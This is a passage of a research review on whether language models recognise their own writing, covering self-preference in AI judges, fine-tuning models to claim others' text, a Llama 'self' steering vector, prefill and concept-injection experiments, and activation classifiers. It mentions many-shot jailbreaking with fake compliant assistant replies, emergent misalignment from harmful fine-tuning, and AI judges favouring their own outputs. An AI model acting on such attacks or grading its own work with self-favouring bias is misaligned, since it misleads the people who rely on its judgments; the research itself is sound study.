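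A better control would measure the quality of each text. An experimenter could show every pair to several other judges that wrote neither text and ask which is better. If they chose Opus's answer over Gemini's in 60% of pairs, and Opus identified its own answer as its own in 75%, the extra 15 points couldn't come from quality that the other judges also see. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* used this logic to measure preference. Applying it to authorship would remove the need for public ratings. Controlling for a judge's private taste would also require that judge's own opinion of the two texts.

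### Claiming what it prefers, or preferring what it claims

The researchers repeated the outside-input tests with the 18 models that could answer without reasoning, and asked them which response was of higher quality. For single texts, they asked whether the response met the judge's own standards.

In paired tests, the judges that most often preferred their own text also most often identified it as their own. Depending on the domain, preference explained 61% to 89% of the variation in recognition (R²). For single texts, the range was 4% to 75%. The link may be weaker there because the scores are so close to 50% that there is little variation to explain.

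This correlation fits the quality heuristic, but it would also fit the opposite explanation, proposed by Panickssery and colleagues, that a judge might recognise its own text and prefer it for that reason. Differences in strength between models could even produce the correlation without recognition and preference influencing each other. Suppose that Opus 4.1 recognises its own texts perfectly and also judges quality perfectly. It will claim its own texts and prefer most of them, because they are better than most rivals' texts. If Llama 3.1 8B is poor at recognition and also writes poorly, it will do neither. With enough such models, the correlation will be high.

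Averages for whole models cannot separate these possibilities, but pairs in which a judge prefers the rival's text can. A judge that relies on quality will identify the rival's text as its own in those pairs. If it identifies its own text instead, it has some information about authorship beyond its judgment of quality. St. Amand and colleagues asked about both preference and authorship for the same texts and have released their data, so someone could check this without a new experiment.

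### Training models to recognise themselves

St. Amand and colleagues also changed recognition directly, by fine-tuning three smaller models to answer the authorship question correctly. Each dataset had only 100 prompts, 80 for training and 20 for checking. The table shows how much the scores changed, in percentage points, on tests the models were not trained on. The models in the first five rows were trained on requests from chatbot conversations, and those in the last four on paired tests in other domains.

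| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen 3.0 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired, outside input | +7 | +2 | +56 |
| Individual, outside input | +13 | −5 | +20 |
| Paired, earlier turns | +7 | +7 | +50 |
| Individual, earlier turns | +4 | 0 | +13 |
| Prefers its own text, paired | +31 | +5 | +47 |
| Summaries | +32 | +7 | −17 |
| Code | 0 | −11 | +33 |
| Sensitive questions | +54 | +22 | −28 |
| Chatbot conversations | +15 | +30 | +18 |

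The training carried over to other tests in most cases, but very unevenly. A judge that practises on text presented as outside input and then improves on text presented as earlier turns has learned more than how to answer one prompt. But Qwen, which improved greatly on new formats, got worse on two of the four new kinds of text, so it had not learned a reliable description of its own writing.

Training on authorship also made all three models prefer their own text more often in paired tests, although they had not been trained on quality. So authorship can influence preference, at least after training. The simplest explanation, though, is that a model might keep picking the style it had learned to pick, whatever the question, because the two prompts are almost identical and both ask for a "1" or a "2". GPT-3.5 seems to have done this with longer summaries.

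The researchers therefore tested the trained models on a different task, ranking many models' answers to the AlpacaEval instructions. After paired training on chatbot conversations, GPT-OSS moved its own answers up by 0.76 places on average and Qwen by 0.45. Training on single texts moved them up less, by 0.14 and 0.37 places, and the effects of other kinds of training were weaker and less consistent. Llama ranked its own answers lower after five of its seven kinds of training, even though it had learned to prefer them in pairs. The habit explanation looks right for Llama, but GPT-OSS and Qwen had learned something that also affected how they ranked many answers. The study didn't check whether the new rankings were more or less accurate.

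### Training models to claim someone else's text

Training can also make a model claim another model's text as its own. St. Amand and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim the texts of Qwen 3.0 30B, and Qwen to claim those of the larger GPT-OSS 120B. Both models also made these false claims on new tests. In the AlpacaEval rankings, GPT-OSS 20B moved Qwen's answers up by 1.14 places after training, and Qwen moved those of GPT-OSS 120B up by 0.33.

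The researchers reason that a new belief about authorship should redirect the model's preference if that preference follows authorship, but not if it follows style alone. The rankings did shift towards the newly claimed author, which favours the authorship explanation. This isn't conclusive, because the training also rewarded the model more than a thousand times for picking a particular style. To separate the effect of the belief from the effect of that reward, one could train another copy to pick the same texts in answer to a question unrelated to authorship or quality, such as which text belongs in folder A. If that copy also ranked Qwen's answers higher, its shift could not be due to the belief "I wrote this".

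It's also unclear whether the models learned to recognise the other model's style or only to reject their own. Every training pair contained one text by the judge and one by the model it was supposed to imitate, so both strategies led to the same choice. Qwen's results look a lot like rejection of its own text. After training on chatbot conversations, its rate of claiming GPT-OSS 120B's answers to sensitive questions rose by 95 points, which means it went from almost always picking its own answer to almost never picking it. GPT-OSS had refused most of those questions, so the two answers were easy to tell apart, and a judge that reversed its earlier choices would produce the same result. The training had no such effect on code.

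The ranking gives some evidence that GPT-OSS learned more than to reject its own text. If it had only moved its own answer to the bottom, each of the other models could have risen by at most one place, but Qwen rose by 1.14. Qwen's own effect was only 0.33 places, which rejection of its own text could explain. Pairs of texts by Qwen and an unrelated third model would be a cleaner test, because they would not include the judge's own text.

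The training results therefore show that a model can learn from about a hundred examples to link the word "mine" to a style, whether or not the style is its own. They do not show what the models knew before training. A model with some knowledge of its own writing should learn the true author faster than a false one, but we cannot tell from the published gains whether it does, because a model that already claims its own text has less room to improve at that than to learn the opposite. To compare the learning speeds, researchers would need to train the same pair of models towards the true answer and towards the false one, with a test after every few examples.

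Training a model to identify its own text may also affect its other behaviour. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied models that start to misbehave widely after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice. Before this training, they trained GPT-4.1 and two open models on 2,000 pairs of news summaries, one by the model itself and one by Claude 2.1, with the correct author as the answer. This usually reduced the later misbehaviour. When the answers were random instead, the two open models misbehaved more. OpenAI's safety checks rejected the GPT-4.1 versions trained on random answers, so the researchers could not measure their behaviour.

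Tagade and colleagues point out that the effect doesn't depend on whether the models really recognise themselves. They think the training strengthens the model's character as an assistant. But random answers, unlike correct ones, are often false and follow no rule that a model could learn. Training a model to always claim Claude's summaries as its own would separate these two differences. If that protected the model as well as training on correct answers did, a consistent idea of "my text" would be enough, whoever had written the text.

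## What does the internal self-recognition direction show?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from models' answers. In 2024, Ackerman and Panickssery also examined the internal activity of the chat version of Llama 3 8B while it decided who had written a text. They found a direction in that activity that controls the decision. Pushing the activity along this direction made the model claim to have written almost any text, and pushing it the opposite way made the model deny having written almost any text. They concluded that the direction is related to the model's concept of "self".

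### How they extracted the vector

Llama 3 8B has 32 layers. For every token, it keeps a list of 4,096 numbers called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. We can treat this list as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and a vector as a direction in that space.

The experimenters showed the model one text at a time, with the original article or opening, and asked who had written it. The model answered with a letter, for example A for "Someone else" and B for "Me". The wording of the options varied, and so did the letter that meant "me". From these trials they took 290 pairs, each with one text by Llama and one by a human, in which the model had judged both texts correctly. They recorded the residual stream just before the model answered and calculated the difference between the two averages,

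v = (1/n) Σ h(own textᵢ) − (1/n) Σ h(human textᵢ),

where h is the residual stream at a given layer and n is 290. Averaging over many pairs should cancel out whatever is particular to one text, such as its subject. They did this separately for each layer, so "the vector" is really a set of vectors, one per layer.

The difference could still include a preference for certain output words. The experimenters therefore built a second vector, u, from simple prompts that asked the model to output "A" or "B", "Yes" or "No", or words such as "My" and "Someone". With u scaled to length 1, they removed its share from v and scaled the result to length 1:

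v′ = v − (v · u)u, and then v̂ = v′ / ‖v′‖.

They used v̂ in three ways:

- Projection measures how far the model's current state lies along the direction: h · v̂.
- Steering pushes the state along it by a chosen amount α: h + αv̂.
- Removal deletes whatever lies along it: h − (h · v̂)v̂.

In a two-dimensional example, if h is (2, 1) and v̂ is (0.6, 0.8), the projection is 2. Steering with an α of 3 moves h to (3.8, 3.4), where the projection is 5. Removing the direction from the original h gives (0.8, −0.6), where the projection is 0.

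The vector doesn't depend much on the kind of summary used to build it. Vectors from the CNN, BBC and Wikipedia texts had cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.90, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The vector from the continuations of human-written openings was less similar to the others, at about 0.5, but that is still far above the near-zero similarity expected between two random directions in so many dimensions. The experimenters also looked at which words the vector makes the model more likely to produce. In one direction these included "my", "I" and "match", and in the opposite direction "their", "different" and "other".

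### Adding and removing the vector

Steering worked best at layers 14 to 16, about halfway through the model, with an α between 3 and 6. At the best settings, the model claimed authorship of every text when the experimenters added the vector and denied it for every text when they subtracted the vector. Without steering, it had claimed authorship of about 35% of the human texts. In the early layers, steering had little effect or made the output degenerate, and after layer 16 its effect quickly faded.

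This shows impressive control over the model's response bias. However, at these settings the model's answer no longer depends on who wrote the text, so it has no sensitivity to authorship.

Removing the vector at layer 16 is a better test of whether the model normally uses it. Claims of authorship fell from about 50% to under 30% on three datasets, so the model seems to rely on this direction when it claims authorship. Removing the vector after layer 16 had no effect, which suggests that the answer is already determined by then. But claims fell regardless of who had written the text. If removal had deleted the model's information about authorship, claims should have fallen for its own texts and risen for the human ones until the two rates met.

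A technical detail makes the fall harder to interpret. Removal sets the projection to zero, and zero may not be a neutral value. If the projection is usually positive when the model considers a question about authorship, zero is already a push towards "someone else". A fairer method is to set every projection to its average, m, over a balanced set of texts:

h − (h · v̂)v̂ + m v̂.

Deleting the differences between texts along the self-recognition direction does not push the model towards either answer. If the model's sensitivity fell after this deletion, the direction would have been carrying information about authorship.

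### Changing the text instead of the answer

Ackerman and Panickssery also tried what they call colouring, which adds the vector at every layer to the tokens of the text being judged, but not to the answer position. Colouring could make the model either claim or deny that it wrote the text. In paired tests, colouring one of the two texts could make the model switch its choice.

The paired result rules out the explanation that the vector simply pushed the model towards saying "me". The model had to pick one of two texts, and such a push would not favour either. The vector must have changed how the model represented the text it was reading. It may have made the text seem like the model's own, or it may have made it seem friendlier, more helpful or more like a chatbot's, which the model then treated as a sign that it had written the text.

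The experimenters then removed the vector from the text tokens and counted how often the model became less confident in the correct answer. This makes it one of the few interventions in the study that tests sensitivity. An intervention with no consistent effect would lower confidence in 50% of trials. On single texts, confidence fell in 55.6% of trials with continuations and 58.1% with answers to Quora questions. On pairs, it fell in 52.9% and 55.9%, and the 52.9% could easily be chance. So the direction carries some information that helps the model separate its texts from human ones, but not much. Deleting a random direction from the same tokens would be a useful comparison, since any damage to the text might make the model a little less certain.

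Ackerman and Panickssery did not expect a large effect here, since a vector built from a few hundred short texts could hardly capture everything about a writing style. That is reasonable, but steering with the vector gives nearly complete control over the model's claims about authorship, while the vector has only a slight effect on whether those claims are right.

### Does the vector just make the model agree?

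The vector might push the model towards "yes" in general, so the experimenters tried it on unrelated questions. In one control task, the model had to say whether a text contained a person's name. Adding the vector at layer 16 did not change its answers, nor did removing it. Subtracting it had a modest effect at high strengths. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that the direction runs from "self" to "not self" and that its negative end therefore overlaps with other kinds of negation.

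Individual examples also suggest that steering does not simply make the model more agreeable. When the user said that someone else had written a text and asked whether the model agreed, the steered model disagreed. It did not disagree when "Yes" was option A, which the model strongly favoured with or without steering.

The vector affects more than claims of authorship. With the vector added, Llama answered that it was Optimus Prime, which the question described as a humanoid robot developed by Tesla. With it subtracted, Llama denied being Llama. Given a news paragraph about election lawsuits, the unsteered model guessed that a journalist had written it, while the steered model claimed to have written it. These examples suggest that the direction relates to claims about "me" in general, whether true or false.

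Other examples show that the vector represents more than self-recognition. When asked for the Roman numeral for one, with V as option A and I as option B, the steered model chose V. Some preference for the letter A evidently remained after the cleaning. At very high strengths, the steered model's output collapsed into repeated statements that it was good. Ackerman and Panickssery note that "good" seems to be part of what the vector represents. This bears on the quality heuristic, because a model in which "mine" and "good" partly share a direction might well claim the better of two texts as its own.

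### What activates it?

The texts that most activated the vector were cheerful and conversational. One described donating socks as a way to show people that we care, and another was a dialogue about shopping at Chanel. The texts at the negative end included curt replies from an online argument and a technical passage about computing. One of the most negative texts was about the self-reference effect, a psychological finding about how people remember things that concern themselves, so the vector does not respond to the self as a topic.

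Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge this pattern. They think the vector's positive end responds to the kind of text that post-training taught the model to produce, and its negative end to the kind it taught the model to avoid. That could be how Llama recognises its own writing, but it would also make the model respond the same way to text by any cheerful chatbot or person.

The base version of Llama 3 8B shows part of the same pattern. In both the base and chat versions, the model's own texts activated the vector more than human texts did, most clearly in layers 4 to 6, even when the model wasn't asked about authorship. For the layer 16 vector in the chat version, the difference averaged across layers and tokens was small but reliable, at 0.0054 on continuations and 0.0061 on Quora answers. But activation correlated with the model's answer only in the chat version, and removing the vector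 did not change the base version's answers.

The researchers interpret this as a two-stage process in which early layers detect features of the text, and the chat model's middle layers use those features to decide whether the model wrote it. The base model also detects these features in its early layers but can't recognise its own text. If the researchers are right, the early signal is therefore about style and requires no self-knowledge, and post-training added the link to "I wrote this".

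*Represented but misread* (2026) tests for this kind of gap between what a model represents and what it reports. It trains probes, which are simple classifiers applied to the residual stream where the answer forms, to detect authorship in the base and final versions of models from six families. The paper argues that post-training changes how models read out what they represent. It also compares the probes with classifiers given only letter sequences, word sequences or 14 surface statistics such as length and punctuation. This control is valuable because a probe that does no better than a word count has found nothing specific to the model.

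Even in the chat model, a text's activation of the vector was only weakly related to the model's verdict. Among Llama's own texts, activation correlated with the probability of claiming authorship at 0.108 on continuations and 0.154 on Quora answers. Among human texts, it correlated with the probability of denying authorship at −0.125 and −0.141 respectively. In both cases, more activation went with more claiming. But these correlations account for only 1% to 2.4% of the variation, so the verdict on a given text depends mostly on other factors.

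### Two readings of the vector

The vector may represent the model itself. On this reading, when Llama reads a text it wrote, it recognises the text, which activates its representation of "self" and leads it to claim authorship. Alternatively, the vector may combine a response to assistant-like style with a tendency to claim authorship, neither of which requires recognition.

The way the experimenters chose their examples cannot separate these readings. They used only correct judgments, so every text by Llama was also one that the model was about to claim, and every human text was one that it was about to deny. Let OC and OD be the average activations for the model's own texts that it claimed and denied, and HC and HD the same for human texts. We can then define an authorship component, which compares texts that received the same answer, and a claiming component, which compares texts by the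 same author:

a = ½[(OC − HC) + (OD − HD)]

c = ½[(OC − OD) + (HC − HD)]

The vector before cleaning is OC − HD, which equals a + c. Removing the nuisance vector takes out preferences for particular words and letters, but not the decision to claim a text, which is part of c. Steering could work entirely through c, and the difference between the model's own texts and human ones could come entirely from a.

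Steering with the vector and removing it at the answer position mostly changed response bias, which fits a readiness to claim authorship. Llama's own texts also activate the vector, which shows that it responds to some property of the text, and colouring shows that it can change how Llama perceives that property. The property need not be authorship, because all the other texts were written by humans. Machine-like prose, politeness or the style of Meta's models would each distinguish Llama's texts from a journalist's.

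Ackerman and Panickssery sensibly used human texts for the comparison that produced the vector, since Llama 3 8B could not tell its own texts from other chat models' texts of the same length. But the model could tell its own texts from human ones without knowing which chatbot it was.

Ackerman and Panickssery suggest using the vector against many-shot jailbreaking, an attack in which a user fills the prompt with invented replies where the assistant complies with harmful requests. A developer could subtract the vector from the user's text, so that the model does not treat the fake replies as its own, or monitor the vector to detect the attack. Monitoring could distinguish real replies from imitations if the vector represents authorship, but would not catch a good imitation if the vector represents assistant-like style.

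### A direction that was never about authorship

Later researchers have mostly studied related directions instead of repeating the extraction in other models. Their results are a reason to be cautious about what steering proves.

In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) used the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. He built a vector from the model's uncertainty about the next word, without any information about who had written the text. He then steered the first 29 of the model's 80 layers with this vector while the model judged 20 of its own one-sentence summaries and 20 by humans. The table gives the average probability that it answered "Me".

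| Steering | Own summaries | Human summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| Whole prompt, towards certainty | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Whole prompt, towards uncertainty | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Only the text before the summary, towards certainty | roughly unchanged | 0.71 |
| Only the summary, strongly in either direction | 0.06 | low |

Steering the whole prompt could make the model claim or deny every text, just as the self-recognition vector could. This effect therefore does not show that a direction represents authorship.

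When he steered only the summary, by contrast, the model stopped claiming its own summaries, whichever direction he used, and never started claiming the human ones. The steering seems to have damaged the evidence the model uses to recognise its text. Ackerman and Panickssery's colouring did make the smaller Llama claim human texts, so their vector carries more than a measure of uncertainty, though the two experiments also used different models.

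G. also looked for a direction whose activation predicted the model's verdicts. The best one had a correlation of about 0.58 with them, and he concludes that several partly redundant signals contribute. Asvin G. and Lindsey's joint paper gives a further reason not to assume that a signal causes a behaviour just because it can be read from the activations. They could easily read the model's uncertainty this way, but steering along that representation barely changed how uncertain the model was.

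A similar problem arose when Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, used the same difference of averages to stop Llama 3.1 8B from favouring its own summaries over GPT-3.5's. Three other models voted on which summary was better. With authorship hidden, the vector reversed 97% of the choices in which Llama had wrongly preferred its own summary, but also 87% of those in which the other models agreed with Llama. When Llama had chosen GPT-3.5's summary, the vector reversed only 23% of its choices. The vector therefore mainly changed Llama's bias again, by pushing it away from its own text regardless of quality.

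### The model or the Assistant?

The same study by G. offers behavioural evidence that the model recognises only a familiar style. He had Llama 3.1 70B write news summaries as 22 different characters, then asked the model, in its ordinary role as the Assistant, whether it had written them. It gave a probability of 0.89 for the librarian's summaries and 0.05 for the pirate's, although the same weights had produced both. It also claimed its base model's summaries about as confidently as its own. He therefore describes the ability as recognising the Assistant, the character that post-training mainly shapes.

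The model denied writing Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence, which it had memorised and could predict very easily, so its self-recognition is not simply a preference for predictable wording.

When the model judged texts while playing a character, its claims usually moved with the role. On average, it gave a probability of 0.78 to texts written by the character it was playing. But it was not consistent between characters: the pirate claimed the dragon's texts with a probability of 0.97, while the dragon claimed the pirate's with only 0.30. For characters far from the Assistant, the best predictor of a claim was

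H(text, read as the Assistant) − H(text, read as the character),

where H is the model's average uncertainty as it reads. A pirate claims a text that the pirate finds easier to follow than the Assistant would. When G. replaced the Assistant in this formula with each of 22 alternatives, the Assistant remained among the three best reference points for seven of the eight most distinctive characters. The model may therefore judge authorship partly by asking whether a text departs from the Assistant's style in the right direction. He had no direct evidence of such a calculation, and a rule based on these measures predicted the claims of a character it had not seen only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.47.

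These results suggest an easy test of the self-recognition vector. Researchers could extract it as usual, then have the model play a pirate and judge whether pirate-style text is its own. If the vector represents whatever the model currently takes to be itself, the text should activate it strongly. If it represents assistant-like style, activation should stay low even when the model correctly identifies the text as its own.

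*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) puts identical messages in the assistant's, user's or system's turn and describes a "self-index", a direction that marks the assistant's messages as the model's own. Style cannot explain this direction, because the wording never changes. Measuring how closely it aligns with Ackerman and Panickssery's vector would be informative. That vector's link with the model's claims disappeared when they left out the markers for whose turn it was.

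### Comparing the model with a sibling

The most direct way to separate the two interpretations is to rebuild the vector using a sibling model's texts in place of the human ones. Features common to machine prose or to the model family should then largely cancel out, provided the texts answer the same prompts and match in length and quality.

Llama 3 8B would be a poor judge for this experiment. Most of its correct answers would be lucky guesses, so a vector built from them would capture little except the decision to say "me". GPT-OSS 120B is a better candidate because it was among the judges that beat equally rated rivals in St. Amand and colleagues' paired tests, its weights are public, and there is a smaller model in the same family, GPT-OSS 20B. The experimenters would first need to check that a classifier can tell the two models' texts apart and that the judge does better than chance.

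Researchers should then keep the wrong answers as well as the right ones. With all four groups (the judge's own texts and its sibling's, each claimed or denied), they can calculate the authorship component a and the claiming component c separately. If the direction reflects self-recognition, a should still separate the judge's texts from its sibling's on new prompts. If it reflects only a familiar style, a should shrink to almost nothing, while c should remain and steer the judge's claims as strongly as before.

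A direction that separates the two models' texts might represent only a small difference in style that the judge doesn't connect with itself. The experimenters could check this by having the sibling judge the same texts and extracting its claiming component too. If the components represent self-recognition, each should respond more strongly to its own model's texts. If both respond more strongly to the same model's texts, they reflect a shared standard, such as quality or friendliness.

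Removing the authorship component would then test whether the judge uses it. Suppose the judge labels 60% of its own texts and 40% of its sibling's as its own. If the component contains all the judge's information about authorship, setting every text's projection onto it to the average should bring both rates to about 50%. If the judge doesn't use the component, both rates should stay about the same. Deleting a direction that only affects how readily the judge labels any text as its own might lower the rates to 35% and 19%, but d′ would still be about 0.5, so the judge would distinguish the two authors as well as before.

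Failing to find an authorship component would be harder to interpret. The information might be spread over several directions, as G. suspects, and a difference of averages could then miss much of it. The experimenters should therefore also train a probe on the full activations. If the probe separated the siblings no better than a classifier given only the text, there would be no evidence that the judge's activations held any information about its authorship beyond what is in the text.

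## Can a model know that it wrote a text without relying on style?

Suppose a model and its sibling answer a question with exactly the same sentence, and the model then has to judge who wrote each copy. If it relies on features of the text, such as style, content or predictability, it must give both copies the same verdict. At best it can estimate the odds. If it would write that sentence 40% of the time and its sibling would write it 20% of the time, the odds are two to one that the sentence is its own. To do better, it would need access to the process that produced the sentence, as a person has when they remember writing a letter.

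A model may have a limited ability to tell whether it wrote a text earlier in the same conversation. For every token it reads or writes, it stores intermediate results in a cache and uses them to process later tokens. These results can contain traces of what the model was about to write. If an experimenter then inserts other words into its reply, those traces remain in the cache, and the model could detect the mismatch without any knowledge of its own style.

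### Putting words in the model's mouth

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models check their replies this way. He used nine models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, along with variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals. Anthropic first announced the results in October 2025, in *Signs of introspection in large language models*.

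The user gave the model a sentence, such as "The basketball bounced off the rim", and asked what word came to mind. Lindsey inserted a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply, a technique called prefilling. The user then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident, and the models typically called it an accident.

A model could give that answer just by noticing that "bread" has nothing to do with basketball, as any reader could. To find out whether the models also used their earlier activations, Lindsey altered those activations and left the text unchanged. He recorded a model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for 100 other words. This gave him a vector for the concept of bread, which he added to the activations on the sentence before the inserted reply. Opus 4.1 then called the word an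 accident less often. In the examples he shows, it also made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

He ran three controls:

- Adding the vector for an unrelated word, to check that the effect depended on the matching concept and not on the disturbance itself.
- Adding the matching vector after the inserted reply, on the user's follow-up question. This did not have a similar effect, so the concept had to be present before the reply.
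- Asking the model to copy out the sentence while the vector was active, to check that the injection had not overwritten the text.

Each condition used 50 pairs of a sentence and an inserted word. The effect appeared only when Lindsey added the vector in a limited range of layers, and it peaked slightly past the middle of the model. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest drop in how often they called the word an accident, and many of the other models showed a smaller one. These comparisons use the layer and strength that worked best for each model. Picking the best of many settings, each with only 50 trials, will produce some apparent effect by chance, so the small effects in the weaker models deserve little weight.

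In a different experiment from the same paper, Opus 4.1 had to notice an injected concept and name it. It succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best setting, and the standard Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Opus 4.1 did best when the concept was injected about two-thirds of the way through the model, in a layer where injections had no effect on the prefill test. Lindsey concludes that the two abilities probably use different mechanisms.

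He cautions that each experiment used only one or a few prompts, that the vectors may carry meanings other than the intended one, and that models never encounter such injections in training. He calls the abilities highly unreliable and does not claim to know the mechanism.

### A stored plan or a poor fit?

The prefill experiment shows that a model's answer about its intentions depends on its earlier activations, but it is less clear that those activations contained an intention. Lindsey added the vector while the model was reading the sentence, so the model may have represented the sentence as partly about bread and then judged that "bread" was a fitting reply. The copying test doesn't rule this out, because a model could copy the words correctly and still represent their meaning wrongly. Lindsey describes a spectrum between a model consulting a stored intention and working out again from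 the input what it would have said.

Critics have raised a related objection to the experiment with injected concepts. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections accurately, but questions whether they represent their own states or only react to an irregularity and report it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Qwen and Llama models detected many injections with no false alarms but often named the wrong concept, so a model can detect an injection without identifying what was injected.

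The content mattered in the prefill test, since the injected concept had to match the inserted word, but an irregularity could still explain the result. "Bread" is a surprising reply given the earlier activations, and adding the concept of bread makes it less surprising. A model that called surprising replies accidents would behave as Opus 4.1 did, without any representation of an intended reply.

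Asvin G. and Lindsey give stronger evidence of a plan, from experiments on Llama 3.1 70B that did not use artificial vectors. They gave the model an open request, such as to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and inserted an opening such as "Haggis is" into its reply. Llama had produced those words itself when asked to describe haggis, so they were in its own style, but it still reported that someone had inserted them. In the five subject areas where this worked reliably, it gave that answer a probability of 0.56 to 0.99.

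The researchers then replaced the cached results for the open request with those for the specific one. The probability fell below 0.01 in four of the five areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. The same replacement could also cause the opposite error, making Llama deny that an answer it had freely given to the open request was its own. They managed this in all eight areas they tried, although the timing that worked varied. The replacement worked even after Llama had finished answering, so Llama seems to compare the answer with the cached results only when it has to judge whether the answer is its own.

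The replacements are hard to interpret because the cache contains the request as well as any plan. If Llama has written about pizza but the cache now indicates that the user asked about haggis, any careful reader would suspect that something was wrong.

Llama's original verdicts are harder to explain without assuming it had a plan. Haggis is a good answer to "Think of a food", so Llama needed some information about what it would have chosen to reject it. But the abrupt opening could have been a clue, because "Haggis is" sounds like the answer to a more specific question. Inserting a natural opening about Llama's second most likely choice of food would remove that clue.

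### Longer insertions bring style back

A longer inserted passage has more style than a single word, which has almost none. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026) asked models about 1,500 trivial questions, such as whether they preferred indie or blockbuster games. For each model, they kept the questions it answered consistently across seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice, as reasoning, as the start of the answer or as a whole earlier reply, and asked the model whether any of its previous text had come from someone else.

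Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on the type, and never denied writing text that was its own. It did best on inserted reasoning, where the most effective prompting raised detection from 35% to 95%. A low detection rate can therefore partly reflect how the experimenter prompts the model.

Style strongly affected the verdicts. The Claude models detected inserted reasoning much more often when another model had reworded it, and detection fell when the inserted text imitated examples of the judge's own writing. Whether the text contradicted the model's preferences mattered less for detection but had a large effect on what the model did next. With inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference in 49% of cases, and in about half of these it still said that it had written the text. If it had based its verdict on comparing the text with a stored plan,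 we would expect it to deny writing the text in most of those cases.

Wang and colleagues also found that models relied on cues unrelated to style or intention. On long programming tasks, some models, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim successful attempts as their own than failed ones. The testing software had accidentally added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages, and Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags as a sign of who had written the messages. So even a model with access to its earlier activations may judge authorship from much simpler cues.

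### Why the access ends with the conversation

The cache belongs to one conversation, so if someone pastes the model's reply into a new one, the model computes new activations for the text, and the traces of its original plan are gone. If it also sees the original question, it can work out what it would probably have said and compare that with the text. This may be useful self-knowledge, but it relies on prediction rather than memory, and it can't distinguish the model's text from that of a sibling that would have said the same thing.

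Most tests of self-recognition present a text in a new conversation, so we can learn little about these tests from the prefill results. Even when St. Amand and colleagues presented texts as the judge's own earlier turns, accuracy on single texts was lower than when they pasted the texts into the user's message.

There is also a limit within a conversation. Leaving aside tiny rounding differences, a standard transformer's activations depend only on its weights and the tokens so far:

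h = f(weights, tokens).

This formula has no term for who wrote the tokens. If a sibling's reply matches the model's own word for word, inserting it gives the model the same activations it would have had after writing the reply itself. The model can therefore check whether it would have written the reply, but not whether it did. Lindsey could change the model's verdict without changing the text only because he altered the activations directly.

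A model with access to the process that produced a text could in principle distinguish a sentence it wrote from an identical one it didn't write, but none of these experiments shows such access. The model would need a record separate from the text, such as a log of everything it has generated.

### Reading authorship from activations

When a model rereads a text, its new activations might still show whether the model wrote it. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, tested this with 8,192 BBC news stories. They had four small models summarise each story in one or two sentences, then read their own summaries and the human-written ones. For each summary, they averaged the model's activations at one layer over all the tokens. They trained a linear classifier on 80% of these averages to tell the model's summaries from the human ones, and tested it on the rest.

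The table compares the classifier with a rule that attributes the more predictable summaries to the model. The scores are AUROC, the percentage of the time that a randomly chosen machine summary ranks above a randomly chosen human one, so guessing gives 50.

| Model | Classifier, with the story | Perplexity, with the story | Classifier, summary only | Perplexity, summary only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
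| Ministral 3 8B | 100 | 99.7 | 99.99 | 32.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.99 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 47.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.96 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.8 | 97.1 | 98.6 | 52.3 |

When the story and instructions were included, perplexity identified a model's own summaries almost as well as the classifier did. Without them, perplexity was useless for the Llama models and misleading for Ministral, which assigned lower perplexity to the human summaries than to its own. Ardoin and colleagues suggest that Ministral may have been trained on some of the BBC material. The classifier worked almost as well without the story, so it must have used something other than overall predictability.

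Length was an obvious alternative explanation, since the human summaries averaged 26 tokens, compared with 31 for Llama 3.1 8B and 44 for Ministral. In a stricter test, the researchers removed capitals and punctuation and kept only the 10% of pairs closest in length, which differed by fewer than 22 characters. Accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point, both overall and in each of five news categories.

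Choice of words is a more likely explanation. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier scored about 97 on the summaries alone even when it used activations from the first layer. That layer has done little more than look up the words and combine each with a few others, so its average activations mostly reflect the vocabulary. The researchers did not compare their classifier with one that used only word counts.

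### Do a model's activations identify its own text best?

The classifiers separated machine text from human text, which a detector of machine prose could also do. A further experiment tested each classifier on summaries by the other three models. Each row in the table represents a classifier trained on one model's activations and on that model's own summaries. The figures are its percentage accuracy when the machine summaries came from the model named at the top of the column.

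| Activations and training text | Text by Llama 3.2 1B | Text by Llama 3.2 3B | Text by Llama 3.1 8B | Text by Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 97.7 | 95.1 | 94.9 | 98.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 94.3 | 98.0 | 96.5 | 98.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.5 | 96.3 | 98.0 | 98.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 77.1 | 80.7 | 80.9 | 99.9 |

In every column, the classifier that used the activations of the model that wrote the text scored best, by 1.2 to 3.4 points over the next best. This lead may not mean that a model has an advantage in processing its own text, because each classifier was also trained on text by the model whose activations it used. Ministral's classifier may have done badly on Llama's summaries because its training data included none, rather than because Ministral's activations contained too little information about them.

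To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train classifiers on Llama's summaries using Ministral's activations, and vice versa. If Llama's activations still gave the best results on Llama's text, the advantage would come from the model reading the text. Until someone does this, we do not know whether a model's activations identify its own text better than another model's activations do.

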